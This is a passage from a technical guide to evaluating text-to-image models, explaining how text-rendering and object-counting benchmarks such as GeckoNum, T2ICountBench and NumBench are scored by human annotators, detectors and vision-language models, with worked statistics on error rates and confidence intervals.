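Suppose a bakery picture should have a large shop sign, a chalkboard and a small brass plate with the opening hours. The sign covers six units of area and rates 4.8, the chalkboard covers three and rates 4.5, and the plate covers one and rates only 2.0 because its letters are blurred. The image scores (28.8 + 13.5 + 2.0)/10, or 4.43. If the model leaves out the plate, which has the hardest text to render, the score rises to 42.3/9, or 4.70.

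TextPecker's quality score has the same problem, since it divides the number of malformed characters by the number of characters drawn. A model that is asked for a hundred words and draws only one, perfectly, gets full marks. On a blank image the formula divides zero by zero, so the tester has to decide in advance how to score it. Dropping blank images from the average would reward a model for drawing nothing.

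Correctness scores can also miss omissions if the length of the transcription determines how much of the target is checked. Zhang and colleagues report each of their measures in two forms. The full form compares the transcription with the whole target, and the truncated form first shortens the target to the length of the transcription. If the sign reads only OPEN DAILY, the full character error rate is 7/17, or 0.41, and the truncated rate is 0. The truncated form is useful for checking the accuracy of the text a model drew, but as an overall score it would not penalize a model for stopping after two correct words.

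The remedy is to start from the list of target strings. The scorer checks whether any detected text matches each string, and a string without a match scores 0 for both correctness and legibility. Testers can also report the share of target strings that are missing, since a model that skips small text needs a different fix from one that misspells it. A string that the detector fails to find looks the same in the data as one the model never drew, so it helps to have a person check the image, or at least to run a second detector, before counting a string as missing.

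### Measuring the reader's own error rate

Testers can check the reader against a sample of hand-transcribed images, as Sampaio and colleagues did. The sample should include images from every model tested and cover the prompt set's range of text lengths, letter sizes and surfaces. About 100 images with short texts are enough for a first check.

Two people transcribe each image independently, without seeing the prompt, because someone who expects DAILY can easily overlook a missing I. They copy mistakes exactly and use a fixed symbol for any character they can't identify. A third person settles any differences. How often the first two disagree is also worth reporting, since no automatic reader can be expected to agree with people more closely than people agree with each other.

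The automatic reader then transcribes the same images with the same settings as in the main test. Its average edit distance from the human transcription is the simplest measure of its accuracy, but counting two kinds of error separately is more informative. The false-blame rate, *f*, is the share of correctly drawn words that the reader gets wrong. The false-excuse rate, *e*, is the share of misspelled or missing words that the reader reports as correct.

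Suppose the 100 images should contain 500 words and, according to the human transcription, 450 are right and 50 are wrong. The reader misreads 18 of the 450 correct words, so *f* is 4%, and it reports 15 of the 50 wrong words as correct, so *e* is 30%. In total it reports 432 + 15 = 447 correct words, an accuracy of 89.4%. The true accuracy is 90%. The two figures are close only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel, even though the reader misses almost a third of the spelling mistakes.

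The errors don't cancel for other models. If the true accuracy is *a*, the reader reports

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

With the same error rates, a model that draws 98% of words correctly scores 94.7%, and one that draws 60% correctly scores 69.6%. The true gap of 38 points shrinks to a measured gap of 25. No model can score above 96%, however well it spells, so differences among the best models are hard to see.

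Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true accuracy:

*a* = (measured accuracy − *e*) / (1 − *f* − *e*)

For the weaker model this is (0.696 − 0.30)/0.66, or 60%. The correction depends on the estimates of *f* and *e*, however, and the estimate of *e* comes from only 50 wrong words. Its standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/50), or 6.5 points, so the true value could be anywhere from about 17% to 43%. Over that range, the weaker model's corrected score falls from about 67% to 50%, while the stronger model's stays between 97% and 98%, because the false-blame rate matters far more when most words are right. Testers who want to correct the scores of weak models should therefore include extra images with many errors in the sample.

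The formula also assumes that the reader has the same error rates on every model's images. A model that often draws ornate lettering may have a higher false-blame rate than one that draws plain capitals, and it would then rank too low. Computing *f* and *e* separately for each model shows whether this happens. If the rates differ clearly, the tester should either correct each model's score with its own rates or have people transcribe all the images that decide the ranking.

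The published result should give the scores from the automatic reader and from the human transcription of the sample, along with both error rates. It should also name the reader and its version, the exact instruction if the reader is a VLM, and the rules for capitals, spaces and punctuation. Commercial VLMs can change without notice, so the check has to be repeated on the same sample before new scores are put in a table with old ones.

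## Writing a counting test and having people count

A counting prompt can be as short as "7 kangaroos", and anyone can score the picture by counting. The harder part is choosing the numbers and objects and deciding beforehand what counts as one object. GeckoNum, a test from Google DeepMind, shows how much these choices matter, because its designers varied most of them separately. In *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models*, Kajić, Wiles and colleagues (2024) used 12 templates to write 1,386 prompts for three tasks: exact numbers, approximate numbers (including zero) and parts of objects.

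### What GeckoNum varies

The last column of the table gives DALL·E 3's accuracy on prompts that use a limited set of nouns. The exact-number prompts in that column ask only for numbers from one to four.

| Task | Prompt type | Example | Prompts | DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | number and noun | 7 kangaroos | 600 | 76% |
| Exact | with a colour | 4 green bottles | 160 | 79% |
| Exact | full sentence | There is 1 fish | 100 | 66% |
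| Exact | two nouns | 3 durians and three bonsais | 100 | 48% |
| Exact | two nouns with colours | Four red cats and four red mushrooms | 100 | 48% |
| Exact | three nouns | 2 parsnips, 3 coconuts and one seahorse | 100 | 52% |
| Exact | with a position | There are three cats above one manatee | 100 | 40% |
| Approximate | one noun | There are many books on the shelf | 24 | 66% |
| Approximate | two nouns | There are fewer tables than pencils | 45 | 40% |
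| Parts | simple fractions | A pizza cut into 3 slices | 36 | 50% |
| Parts | one object broken | two forks, one of them in two pieces | 15 | 46% |
| Parts | unequal or two-coloured parts | a banana in two pieces, one twice the size | 6 | 48% |

When prompts named a second object, accuracy fell by 28 points for DALL·E 3 and 39 points for Midjourney v6. GeckoNum scores each noun separately, so the drop doesn't come from having to get two counts right at once. Scores would have been even lower if both counts had to match. Adding a position lowered accuracy further for all twelve models, though DALL·E 3's drop was not statistically significant. Adding a colour to a single object had no consistent effect, significantly lowering accuracy in three of the twelve models and raising it in one.

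Ten of the twelve models did better when the number was written as a word than as a digit. Stable Diffusion 3, for example, drew one to four objects correctly 70% of the time with words and 51% with digits. A test should therefore use one form throughout or split the prompts evenly between the two. Nine models also did better with common nouns such as "dog" than with rarer ones such as "axolotl", but the test used only about 40 nouns, so this may not hold for others.

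People use phrases such as "a few" consistently enough to score. When Kajić and colleagues compared annotators' descriptions of pictures with counts of the objects in them, every picture with three to seven objects had the label "few", and those with more than ten had the label "many". DALL·E 3 got "many" right 98% of the time but "no" only 48%, and the other eleven models got "no" right 5% to 35% of the time. A prompt for a watermelon with no seeds still contains the word "seeds", which may be why models draw them. Prompts for equal quantities, such as "as many tables as pencils", were harder still, and no model got more than 10% of them right. Zero and approximate amounts need separate scores, because averaging them with exact counts hides these failures.

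The table below gives the scores of the best model in each family. The first four columns show how often it drew the right number of objects when the prompt contained only a number and a noun.

| Model | 1 object | 2 | 3 | 4 | All exact prompts | Approximate and zero | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 94% | 76% | 67% | 44% | 45.2% | 48.7% | 48.8% |
| Midjourney v6 | 84% | 83% | 71% | 48% | 42.5% | 35.0% | 48.9% |
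| Stable Diffusion 3 | 74% | 72% | 50% | 46% | 40.0% | 33.9% | 47.8% |
| Muse-B | 69% | 63% | 40% | 30% | 39.8% | 24.6% | 46.2% |
| Imagen-C | 74% | 73% | 55% | 35% | 34.9% | 27.0% | 50.6% |
| Random answers | | | | | 10.0% | 24.6% | 50.0% |

DALL·E 3 drew the right number of objects about a quarter of the time when asked for five. When asked for ten, it was right at most 7% of the time, and 84% of its images contained more than ten. The scores for prompts about parts of objects are hard to interpret because annotators answered yes-or-no questions that a program generated from the prompt, and for "one apple and half of another apple" a picture earns credit just for containing apples.

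The June 2024 preprint covers seven models, all from the DALL·E 3, Imagen and Muse families. The version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year adds Midjourney v6 and four Stable Diffusion models, for a total of twelve. Both versions report 52,721 images and 479,570 human annotations. Twelve models with five images per prompt would produce about 83,000 images, so those totals seem to describe only the original seven. The twelve models and their scores are now out of date, but the prompts have remained in use. For example, Google later used them to evaluate Imagen 3.

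### How GeckoNum's annotators worked

Kajić and colleagues recruited 25 people through a crowdsourcing platform, and five of them looked at each image. For exact numbers, they answered a question such as "How many koalas are in the image?" without seeing the prompt. Hiding the prompt matters because someone who knows it was for seven koalas is more likely to count a doubtful shape as the seventh.

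The annotators typed a number, or "10+" for anything above ten. They could enter half an object as 0.5, give a range when the count was unclear, and give two numbers when some objects were clearly in the background. The team kept only the foreground number, replaced each range with its average, rounded up, and took the most common of the five answers as the count.

All five annotators gave the same number in 77.5% of cases, and at least three did in 96.5%. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.865. Some disagreements were about what counted as the object. For a picture of eggs out of their shells, three people counted four and two counted none, and some annotators later explained that they regarded a fried egg as a dish. Testers can avoid this by choosing objects that have one usual form and a clear outline.

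### T2ICountBench

T2ICountBench, the 2025 test in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help*, focuses on plain counting, with up to 15 objects. Each prompt names one kind of object from six categories (fruit, people, animals, shapes, furniture and plants) and gives the number in digits. The paper reports 525 prompts per model, but all combinations of its 15 numbers, six categories, three scenes and three styles would make 810. A total of 525 would fit 15 numbers, seven categories and five combinations of scene and style. Anyone comparing a new model with the published scores should first check the prompt list.

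The paper defines three levels of difficulty, and the 15 models scored as follows.

| Level | Objects requested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 to 5 | about 60% to 80% |
| Medium | 6 to 10 | about 10% to 30% |
| Hard | 11 to 15 | under 10% for all but three models |

Imagen 3 had the highest average pass rate over all levels, at 43%, and Recraft V3 had the lowest, at 25%. A prompt passes if at least one of its four images is correct, so these rates are higher than the share of individual images that are correct. A model that has a 20% chance of getting each image right would pass 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, of prompts. If all prompts were equally hard, a pass rate of 10% would mean that about 2.6% of individual images were right.

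Scenery had a larger effect than style. With the style fixed as plain, average accuracy was 42% for home scenes and 21% for city scenes, and Imagen 3 fell from 58% to 16%. When a prompt asked for eight trees in a city, the models often drew a street lined with many more. Accuracy in the paper's figures averages 42% for people and animals and 26% for plants, although the paper describes the differences between object categories as minimal. Plants are common in backgrounds, which may explain part of the gap.

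Five graduate students judged every set of four images. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.58. Kappa is (*P* − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ), where *P* is the share of rater pairs that agree and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. About a third of all results were passes, so two raters would agree by chance about 55% of the time, and a kappa of 0.58 means that they agreed about 81% of the time. The remaining disagreement matters little for the fall from easy to hard prompts, but it could easily reorder models two or three points apart.

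### Small numbers and crowds in 2026

Asking a model to draw four chairs is now almost a separate test from asking it to draw 25. The strongest open models usually get small numbers right. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, checked 1,140 images by hand from each of three models. The prompts were for two to four phones, chairs or traffic lights, or for an object with three to six parts, such as a dresser with six drawers. Qwen-Image-2512 passed on 92.0% of images, Z-Image on 71.3% and FLUX.2 [dev] on 66.6%. Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2 [dev] together drew the right number of chairs in 359 of 360 images, so chairs no longer separate those two models.

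When asked for more than ten objects, every model that people have checked usually draws the wrong number. In *Same Layout, Different Count* (Yue and Vance, 2026), paid annotators counted the objects in 3,088 images from five open models. The table shows how often the count was exact for requests of 12 to 30 objects. It also shows order, which is measured on pairs of images of the same object, made from the same starting noise but with different requested numbers. Order is the share of pairs, excluding ties, in which the larger request produced more objects. A model that ignores the number would score about 50% on order.

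| Model | Exact, 12 to 30 objects | Order, 2 to 8 objects | Order, 12 to 25 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 21% | 99% | 78% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 13% | 89% | 73% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 4% | 80% | 57% |
| SDXL | 3% | 89% | 65% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 0% | 90% | 47% |

The order score in the last column shows whether a model responds to the requested number, which exact-count accuracy can miss. Yue and Vance simulated a model whose counts differ from the requested number by a random factor, as a person's guess at the size of a crowd might. It was exact only 5% to 7% of the time, but its order score was between 72% and 80%. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was exact about as rarely, but its order score was close to chance, so it hardly responded to the number. FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image do respond, though loosely. Each model was tested on only 16 kinds of object, so the margins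 are wide (65% to 90% for Qwen-Image) and the smaller differences between models are uncertain.

Partial credit for near misses doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model always draws 16 objects when asked for 12, 16, 20, 25 and 30. Its errors are 33%, 0%, 20%, 36% and 47% of the requested numbers, an average of 27%. The simulated guesser's average error was between 25% and 38%, depending on how loosely it guessed, so a model that never varies its answer can score better than one that follows the request.

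Supplying the layout helps models count, as it did in the FLUX noise experiments by Zhao and colleagues. When Yue and Vance started Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from a partly noised grid of the right number of objects, people found the exact number in 59% of images, compared with 4% from the prompt alone. This method requires control of the starting noise, which commercial services rarely offer. Testing small numbers shows whether a user can rely on a prompt such as "four chairs", while testing numbers above ten mostly shows whether the number has any influence. Checking whether the counts rise in order with the numbers requested measures that influence better.

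People's counts of large groups of objects are also uncertain. Three annotators counted 14,400 images for Wadhwa and colleagues, and their agreement (kappa) fell from 0.82 for requests of up to 25 objects to 0.58 for 26 to 50 and 0.33 for 76 to 100. When two groups counted the same Stable Diffusion pictures of 12 to 30 objects, their final counts differed by about 12% on average, or two or three objects in 20. Whether an image is scored as an exact match at 25 objects therefore depends partly on who counted.

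Neither of the 2026 studies that counted by hand included GPT-Image-2 or Nano Banana Pro. Wadhwa and colleagues had people count objects in images from commercial systems, but their published model scores come from detectors.

### A procedure for counting crowds

Typing a count into a text box works poorly for large numbers. Yue and Vance had people click on each object, which left a numbered dot, so nobody lost their place or counted the same object twice. The annotators could zoom in and mark a picture as uncertain, and they didn't know the requested number or the model. They also said whether the things they had marked looked like the named object. Yue and Vance added that question after a pilot in which people counted shapes that hardly resembled it.

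Two people counted the objects in each picture. If their counts differed, a third person counted too, and the researchers used the median of the three. They also mixed in pictures with a known number of objects as checks. They discarded a person's answers and had the pictures counted again if that person had done at least two checks and was off by more than two objects on more than half of them, or if they spent under three seconds on a typical picture.

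Having people count is cheap. In the first three rounds of the study, the first two counts agreed for 57% of the pictures. With a third count for the rest, 1,000 pictures would need about 2,430 counts. At the study's rate of 10 cents each, they would cost about $243, before platform fees and check pictures.

### Rules for awkward objects

Annotators need written rules for cases that often come up in the pictures. The rules below draw on the studies above, except the one on reflections, which is a common-sense convention.

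| Case | Rule |
|---|---|
| Cut off by the edge of the picture | Count it if it is clearly a separate object of the right kind. |
| Merged with another | Count the bodies that can be told apart. If they can't, mark the picture as ambiguous. |
| Reflected in a mirror or water | Count the object, not its reflection. |
| In the background | Count it if it is recognisable, and record it separately. Ignore blurs. |
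| Malformed | Count it only if it still looks like the named object. |

An invented example shows how much the counting rules matter. The prompt is "four cats". In the picture, three cats sit on a rug, and another is walking out of the frame on the left, with only its hindquarters and tail visible. A mirror reflects one of the cats on the rug, and another cat sits on a wall outside the window.

| What the annotator counts | Cats | Result |
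|---|---|---|
| Whole cats in the room | 3 | fail |
| The same, plus the cat leaving the picture | 4 | pass |
| The same, plus the cat outside | 5 | fail |
| The same, plus the reflection | 6 | fail |

An annotator who counts the cat outside but not the one leaving the picture also gets four. Two people could agree that the image passes while counting different cats, which is a reason to keep the clicks as well as the totals.

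The rules for processing annotators' answers can affect whether an image passes just as much. For a GeckoNum prompt requesting one manatee, a model drew an animal that the five annotators counted as 1.5, 1.5, 1, 2 and 1. The most common answer is two if the halves are rounded up, so the image fails, but one if they are rounded down, so it passes.

A single rule can also change the ranking of models. Li and colleagues passed an image only if it was valid, meaning it could be counted fairly, and showed the right number. For traffic lights, one unit meant one pole with one vertical signal head. A pole with several heads made the whole image invalid, even if every light was easy to see. Only 84 of 540 traffic-light images from FLUX.2 [dev] were valid, compared with 474 of 540 from Qwen-Image-2512. Traffic lights made up 180 of the 1,140 scored images per model. Without them, FLUX.2 [dev]'s pass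 rate rises from 67% to about 76%, and its order relative to Z-Image changes. The rule is defensible, but it is also reasonable to count three heads on one pole as three traffic lights.

The raters in that study disagreed mostly about which images were valid. When two raters both accepted an image, their counts matched 98% of the time, but for traffic-light images, raters disagreed about validity 14% of the time. All the raters were authors of the paper, so people who hadn't helped write the rules might disagree more often.

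### How many prompts are enough

Even perfect annotators can't rescue a test that is too small. DrawBench has 19 counting prompts. Suppose a model draws one image for each and gets ten right, an accuracy of 53%. The simple formula of two standard errors either side is unreliable for so few images, and the Wilson interval is a better choice:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

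Here *p* is the measured accuracy, *n* is the number of images and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 10/19 and *n* = 19, this gives (0.627 ± 0.246)/1.202, or about 32% to 73%. A second model that got 13 right would have an interval of 46% to 85%, so the test couldn't show which model counts better.

Generating four images per prompt gives 76 images but much less than four times the information, because images from the same prompt are correlated. If the correlation is *r*, the 76 images give about as much information as 76/(1 + 3*r*) independent ones. With *r* = 0.5 that is about 30, and the interval is still 36% to 69%. New prompts with different objects add more information than new seeds for the same prompts.

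DrawBench's 19 counting prompts cover the numbers one to five, so there are only about four for each number. If a model gets four images out of four right, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its accuracy still extends down to 51%. Narrowing the interval to ten percentage points either side takes about 96 independent images when accuracy is near 50%, so a test that reports each number from one to ten separately needs nearly 1,000 images.

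## Counting objects automatically

Yue and Vance's click-and-count procedure costs about 24 cents a picture. For *NumBench*, Wadhwa and colleagues generated 10.24 million images with the four systems they ran themselves. Counting the objects in those images that way would cost about $2.5 million, so tests of this size depend on software. Testers use either an object detector or a VLM that answers the question "how many?" Both make more mistakes as the number of objects grows, so a fall in a counting score can come from the image model or from the counting software.

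### From boxes to a count

An object detector returns a list of boxes for a named object, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Some detectors, such as the YOLO family, recognise only a fixed list of objects, while others, such as Grounding DINO, accept any name as text. To get a count, the tester discards every box below a chosen confidence threshold, removes duplicates and counts the boxes that remain.

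A detector often proposes several boxes for one object. The usual remedy, non-maximum suppression, keeps the most confident box, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the most confident box left. The usual measure of overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes are 100 pixels square and one sits 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, an overlap of 0.67. A cutoff of 0.5 removes the less confident box. But if two real loaves have boxes of this size, and one loaf is partly behind the other and 30 pixels to the side, the overlap is 7,000/13,000, or 0.54, so the same cutoff removes one loaf from the count.

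The threshold can change the count just as easily. Suppose a prompt asks for five loaves and the picture shows five. After removing duplicates, the detector has these six boxes.

| Box around | Confidence |
|---|---|
| a loaf at the front | 0.94 |
| another loaf at the front | 0.91 |
| a third loaf at the front | 0.88 |
| a half-hidden loaf | 0.58 |
| a small loaf at the back | 0.41 |
| a paper bag | 0.34 |

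A threshold of 0.3 gives a count of six loaves, 0.4 gives five, 0.5 gives four and 0.6 gives three. The picture passes only if the threshold is between 0.34 and 0.41. A tester should therefore choose the threshold using separate images with known counts, use the same one for every model and publish it.

### Three measures of a count

Exact-count accuracy is the share of images in which the counted number equals the requested number. Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between the two numbers. Relative precision is one minus the ratio of that difference to the requested number, with negative results set to 0. The table shows all three for single images whose prompt asks for twenty objects.

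| Objects counted | Exact match | Absolute error | Relative precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 19 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 25 | 0 | 5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 45 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

Exact match suits someone who needs a specific number of objects, such as four chairs, but counting errors distort it more than any other measure. If the automatic counter misses a single object, a correct picture fails, while a miscount only occasionally makes a wrong picture pass.

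Relative precision is more lenient and adjusts for the number of objects requested. One missing object lowers the score by 0.05 when the prompt specifies twenty and by 0.5 when it specifies two. But a model whose output doesn't depend on the requested number can still score well. Yue and Vance's imaginary model that always draws sixteen objects would score 0.73.

Some tests also report tolerance accuracy, the share of images whose count is within a fixed distance of the number requested. Zhao and colleagues allowed an error of two. The version of FLUX.1-dev they trained on 5,000 pasted pictures produced the exact number in 20.0% of images and had a tolerance accuracy of 51.2%. For requests of up to ten, those figures were 77.8% and 100%. An allowance of two is too generous for such small numbers, because a picture of four cats passes when the prompt asks for two.

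The average of the counted number minus the requested number shows whether a model draws too many objects or too few, which none of these measures shows. It takes no extra work to compute.

### How far detectors agree with people

CoCoCount, a widely used set of 200 counting prompts from *Make It Count* (Binyamin, Tewel and colleagues, 2024), was designed for automatic scoring. Its 20 kinds of object come from COCO, a collection of labelled photographs on which many detectors train. The prompts follow the pattern "a photo of four cats", and half add a setting such as "on the grass". They request two, three, four, five, seven or ten objects, with 33 or 34 prompts for each number. *ATHENA* (2026), which presents a method for improving counts, found only 161 distinct prompts among the 200 and added a balanced extension with 72 prompt wordings for each number from two to ten.

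Binyamin and colleagues counted objects with the detector YOLOv9 at its default settings and also had three people judge each image. The table shows the share of images with the right number of objects. Their own method, CountGen, corrects the layout of objects while SDXL generates the image.

| System | YOLOv9 | People |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 28% | 26% |
| DALL·E 3 | 25% | 38% |
| SDXL with random layouts | 29% | 30% |
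| CountGen | 50% | 54% |

DALL·E 3 scored three points below SDXL when YOLOv9 counted the objects, but 12 points above it when people did. The raters also rejected images with badly formed objects, which should have lowered their scores relative to the detector's, so the detector must have miscounted many correct DALL·E 3 images. For the other systems in the table, the two scores are within four points of each other. The detector's error rate on one model's images may therefore not hold for another's.

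Small checks can hide such differences. *D2D* (2025), which uses a detector's output to improve counts in generated images, compared people with YOLOv9 and with CountGD, a model built for counting, on 50 prompts. SDXL's accuracy was 10% by all three measures. CountGen's was 32% when judged by people, 38% with YOLOv9 and 34% with CountGD, so the largest gap was three images. Comparing detectors with people matters most for methods like *D2D*, because optimising images against a detector could raise the detector's count without adding real objects.

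Detectors have more trouble with crowded pictures. Yue and Vance tested three detectors that accept object names as text, using pictures in which they had arranged a known number of cut-out objects in a grid. The table shows how often each detector got the exact number.

| Detector | 12 objects | 20 objects | 30 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 90% | 83% | 83% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 75% | 40% |
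| OWLv2 | 69% | 60% | 40% |

These pictures are easy because the objects have clean outlines and don't overlap. On a broader range of objects, SAM 3 detected nothing in 16% to 23% of such pictures, mostly for a few kinds of object it failed to recognise. Testers can catch this failure with little effort by having a person look at every image with a count of zero.

SAM 3 usually counted too few objects in generated images. For FLUX.2 [klein], it matched the human count in 56% of images and found 3.2 fewer objects on average. When the prompt asked for 25 objects, the median human count was 20 and SAM 3's was 10. Grounding DINO's errors were worse. It found fewer objects in FLUX.2 [klein] images when the prompt asked for 25 than when it asked for 12, although the human counts rose.

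Some of this disagreement arises because people also count differently from each other. Two people counting independently agreed on 55% of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's images, and SAM 3 matched the final human count on 54%. But SAM 3 tended to undercount, and averaging over more images doesn't remove that bias.

Undercounting also distorts comparisons at small numbers. For requests of two to eight objects, people found the exact number in 59% of FLUX.2 [klein]'s images and 36% of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's. With SAM 3's counts, the figures were 39% and 31%, so the lead shrank from 23 points to 8. Each model had only 64 images, but the change is large enough to be a serious concern for any leaderboard that relies on one detector.

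As with OCR software, testers should check the detector against human judgments on a sample of images from every model, and repeat the check when new image models appear. GenEval's detector-based scores, for example, agree less well with human judgments on newer models.

### Asking a vision-language model

A VLM can count objects without a threshold or a list of boxes. The tester gives it the image and asks "How many loaves are in the image?", without mentioning the requested number. The VLM can also follow rules that a detector can't easily apply, such as ignoring reflections. But its answer is only a number, which doesn't show which objects it counted, whereas a tester can draw a detector's boxes on the image and see any mistakes.

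VLMs of 2025 were poor at exact counts even in very simple pictures. In *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested eight VLMs on pictures of up to twenty identical triangles, squares or circles, drawn without overlaps on a white background. Seven of the eight gave the exact number for only 26% to 58% of the pictures with one kind of shape. The paper describes counting with one kind of shape as reliable, but these seven scores don't support that. With three kinds of shape, scored separately, accuracy fell from 44% to 23% for GPT-4o and from 58% to 30% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

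Most of the errors were small. Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by an average of 4% of the true number in pictures with one kind of shape. A VLM with errors this small is usable for relative precision but not for exact match, where being off by one object scores the same as being off by ten.

*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that VLMs in earlier evaluations struggled to give exact counts of about five or more objects. Newer VLMs do better on ordinary photographs. In *HoloCount*, Deng, Qiao and Wan (2026) tested more than 20 VLMs on 182 questions about everyday scenes with up to 20 objects. They also used a script to generate 100 dense pictures, each with a known number of symbols on a blank canvas. The table shows the share of answers that were exact or within 10% of the true number for four of the VLMs.

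| VLM | Up to 20 objects, exact | Dense, exact | Dense, within 10% | Dense, mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.5% | 0% | 6% | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.8% | 1% | 12% | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.1% | 3% | 32% | 32.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.0% | 3% | 29% | 32.6 |

Qwen3.5-397B, the strongest open model overall, reached 92.9% on the everyday scenes. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the dense pictures, with 49% of its counts exact and 82% within 10%. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got none exactly right, so progress is fast and a published error rate for one VLM is a poor guide to the next. Letting the Qwen3.5 models reason before answering raised their average score by 10.6 to 15.4 points across all kinds of question.

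Deng and colleagues also asked VLMs about objects that weren't in the picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered zero only 55% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B did so 96% of the time. A VLM that makes this mistake may find objects that the image model left out. When pictures contradicted common knowledge, such as a cat with three legs, most VLMs did badly, and even the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right only 74% of the time. So a VLM can report what such a picture usually shows instead of what is there.

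Multiple-choice tests can overstate how precisely a VLM counts. *NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open VLMs on 10,800 pictures of 1 to 100 apples, butterflies or human figures. Qwen3-VL-8B was the most accurate, at 84%. But the pictures used only twelve different numbers, the largest being 46, 74 and 100, and the VLMs chose their answers from a list. Telling 74 from 100 is much easier than telling 74 from 75. When Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong, it missed by an average of 21 objects, and the VLMs generally guessed too low for large numbers.

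A dedicated counting model can still beat a general VLM. Zhao and colleagues tested CountGD and the small VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pictures of two to ten objects. On clean line drawings, CountGD gave the exact count 98% of the time and Qwen 85%. In cluttered, realistic scenes, they scored 84% and 70%. Each score comes from 90 pictures. Both models were about 14 points less accurate on the cluttered scenes, so a check on clean pictures overstates how well either would count objects in ordinary generated images.

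### NumBench's prompts

NumBench, from August 2026, is the largest of the counting tests. Wadhwa and colleagues collected 1,600 object categories from seven image collections and wrote 160,000 core prompts, half naming one category and half naming two. In the single-category prompts, each category appears 50 times and each number from 1 to 100 appears 800 times, so no object or number dominates the score.

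*NumBench* has 160,000 core prompts. Each is written with and without a layout instruction (a grid, a scene or a random arrangement), and each of those versions has a clean and a modified wording, for a total of 640,000 prompts. The modified wording adds two or three terms such as "blurry", "merged" or "cropped". Merged or cropped objects are hard for anyone to count, so half of *NumBench* differs from ordinary use, and its averages are probably lower than the same models would get on plain requests.

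The test covers nine systems, each of which drew four images per prompt. Two are open models, SDXL and FLUX.2 [dev]. Two are methods built to control objects, CountGen and Bounded Attention, which confines each object to its own box. These four ran on every prompt. The other five are commercial systems from OpenAI, Google (Gemini), Midjourney and xAI (Grok), along with OpenAI's Sora, and they ran on a balanced subset of 3,200 prompts.

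### The confidence-weighted score

NumBench combines three detectors, OW-DETR, Grounding DINO and OWL-ViT. For its basic score, it counts the boxes from each detector with a confidence of at least 0.5, averages the three counts and computes relative precision. Because this method counts a box at 0.51 fully and ignores one at 0.49, Wadhwa and colleagues added a confidence-weighted score.

The weighted score starts by correcting each detector's confidence, because detectors differ in how sure they are of the same evidence. The correction is

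corrected confidence = σ(logit(*c*)/*τ*)

where *c* is the raw confidence, logit(*c*) is ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)), σ is the function that reverses the logit, and *τ* is a number fitted for each detector on 5,000 separate images. Grounding DINO has a *τ* of 1.42, so its raw confidence of 0.80 becomes 0.73. OWL-ViT has a *τ* of 0.93, and its 0.80 becomes 0.82.

The scorer then drops weak boxes, using a threshold that depends on the requested number *n*. It is 0.7 for up to three objects and 0.3 for ten or more, and in between it falls in a straight line, 0.7 − 0.4(*n* − 3)/7. The low threshold for crowds keeps more of the small, faint objects. For each detector, the scorer adds up the confidences of the remaining boxes instead of counting them, and it averages the three sums to get a weighted count *n̂*. With *k* categories in the prompt, the score is

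score = max(0, 1 − (1/*k*) × sum of |*n̂ᵢ* − *nᵢ*|/*nᵢ*)

Scoring each category separately catches pictures in which only the total is right. Suppose the prompt is "three cats and two dogs" and the picture shows five cats. The total is correct, but the relative error is 2/3 for cats and 2/2 for dogs. The average error is 5/6, so the score is 1/6.

That example assumes perfect detection. With real detectors, even a correct picture scores below 1 because the confidences are added up. In the picture of five loaves, the threshold for five objects is 0.586, which just excludes the half-hidden loaf at 0.58. If the confidences are already corrected and there is only one detector, the weighted count is 0.94 + 0.91 + 0.88, or 2.73, and the score is 0.55. The basic score, based on a count of four boxes, is 0.80.

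The weighting can also favour a wrong picture over a correct one. If the prompt asks for 20 objects and every object has a confidence of 0.8, a picture with exactly 20 gets a weighted count of 16 and a score of 0.80. A picture with 25 gets a weighted count of 20 and a perfect score. Their basic scores would be 1 and 0.75. A weighted score of 0.69 therefore doesn't mean that the model was off by 31%, and the score is most useful for comparing systems whose objects the detectors recognise equally well.

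### What NumBench found

The table shows the weighted scores of the four systems that ran the full set.

| System and categories per prompt | 1–25 objects | 26–50 | 51–75 | 76–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, one | .553 | .360 | .222 | .076 |
| FLUX.2 [dev], one | .560 | .367 | .231 | .081 |
| CountGen, one | .692 | .485 | .311 | .129 |
| Bounded Attention, one | .623 | .442 | .284 | .110 |
| SDXL, two | .445 | .271 | .125 | .038 |
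| FLUX.2 [dev], two | .450 | .278 | .131 | .040 |
| CountGen, two | .610 | .410 | .230 | .088 |
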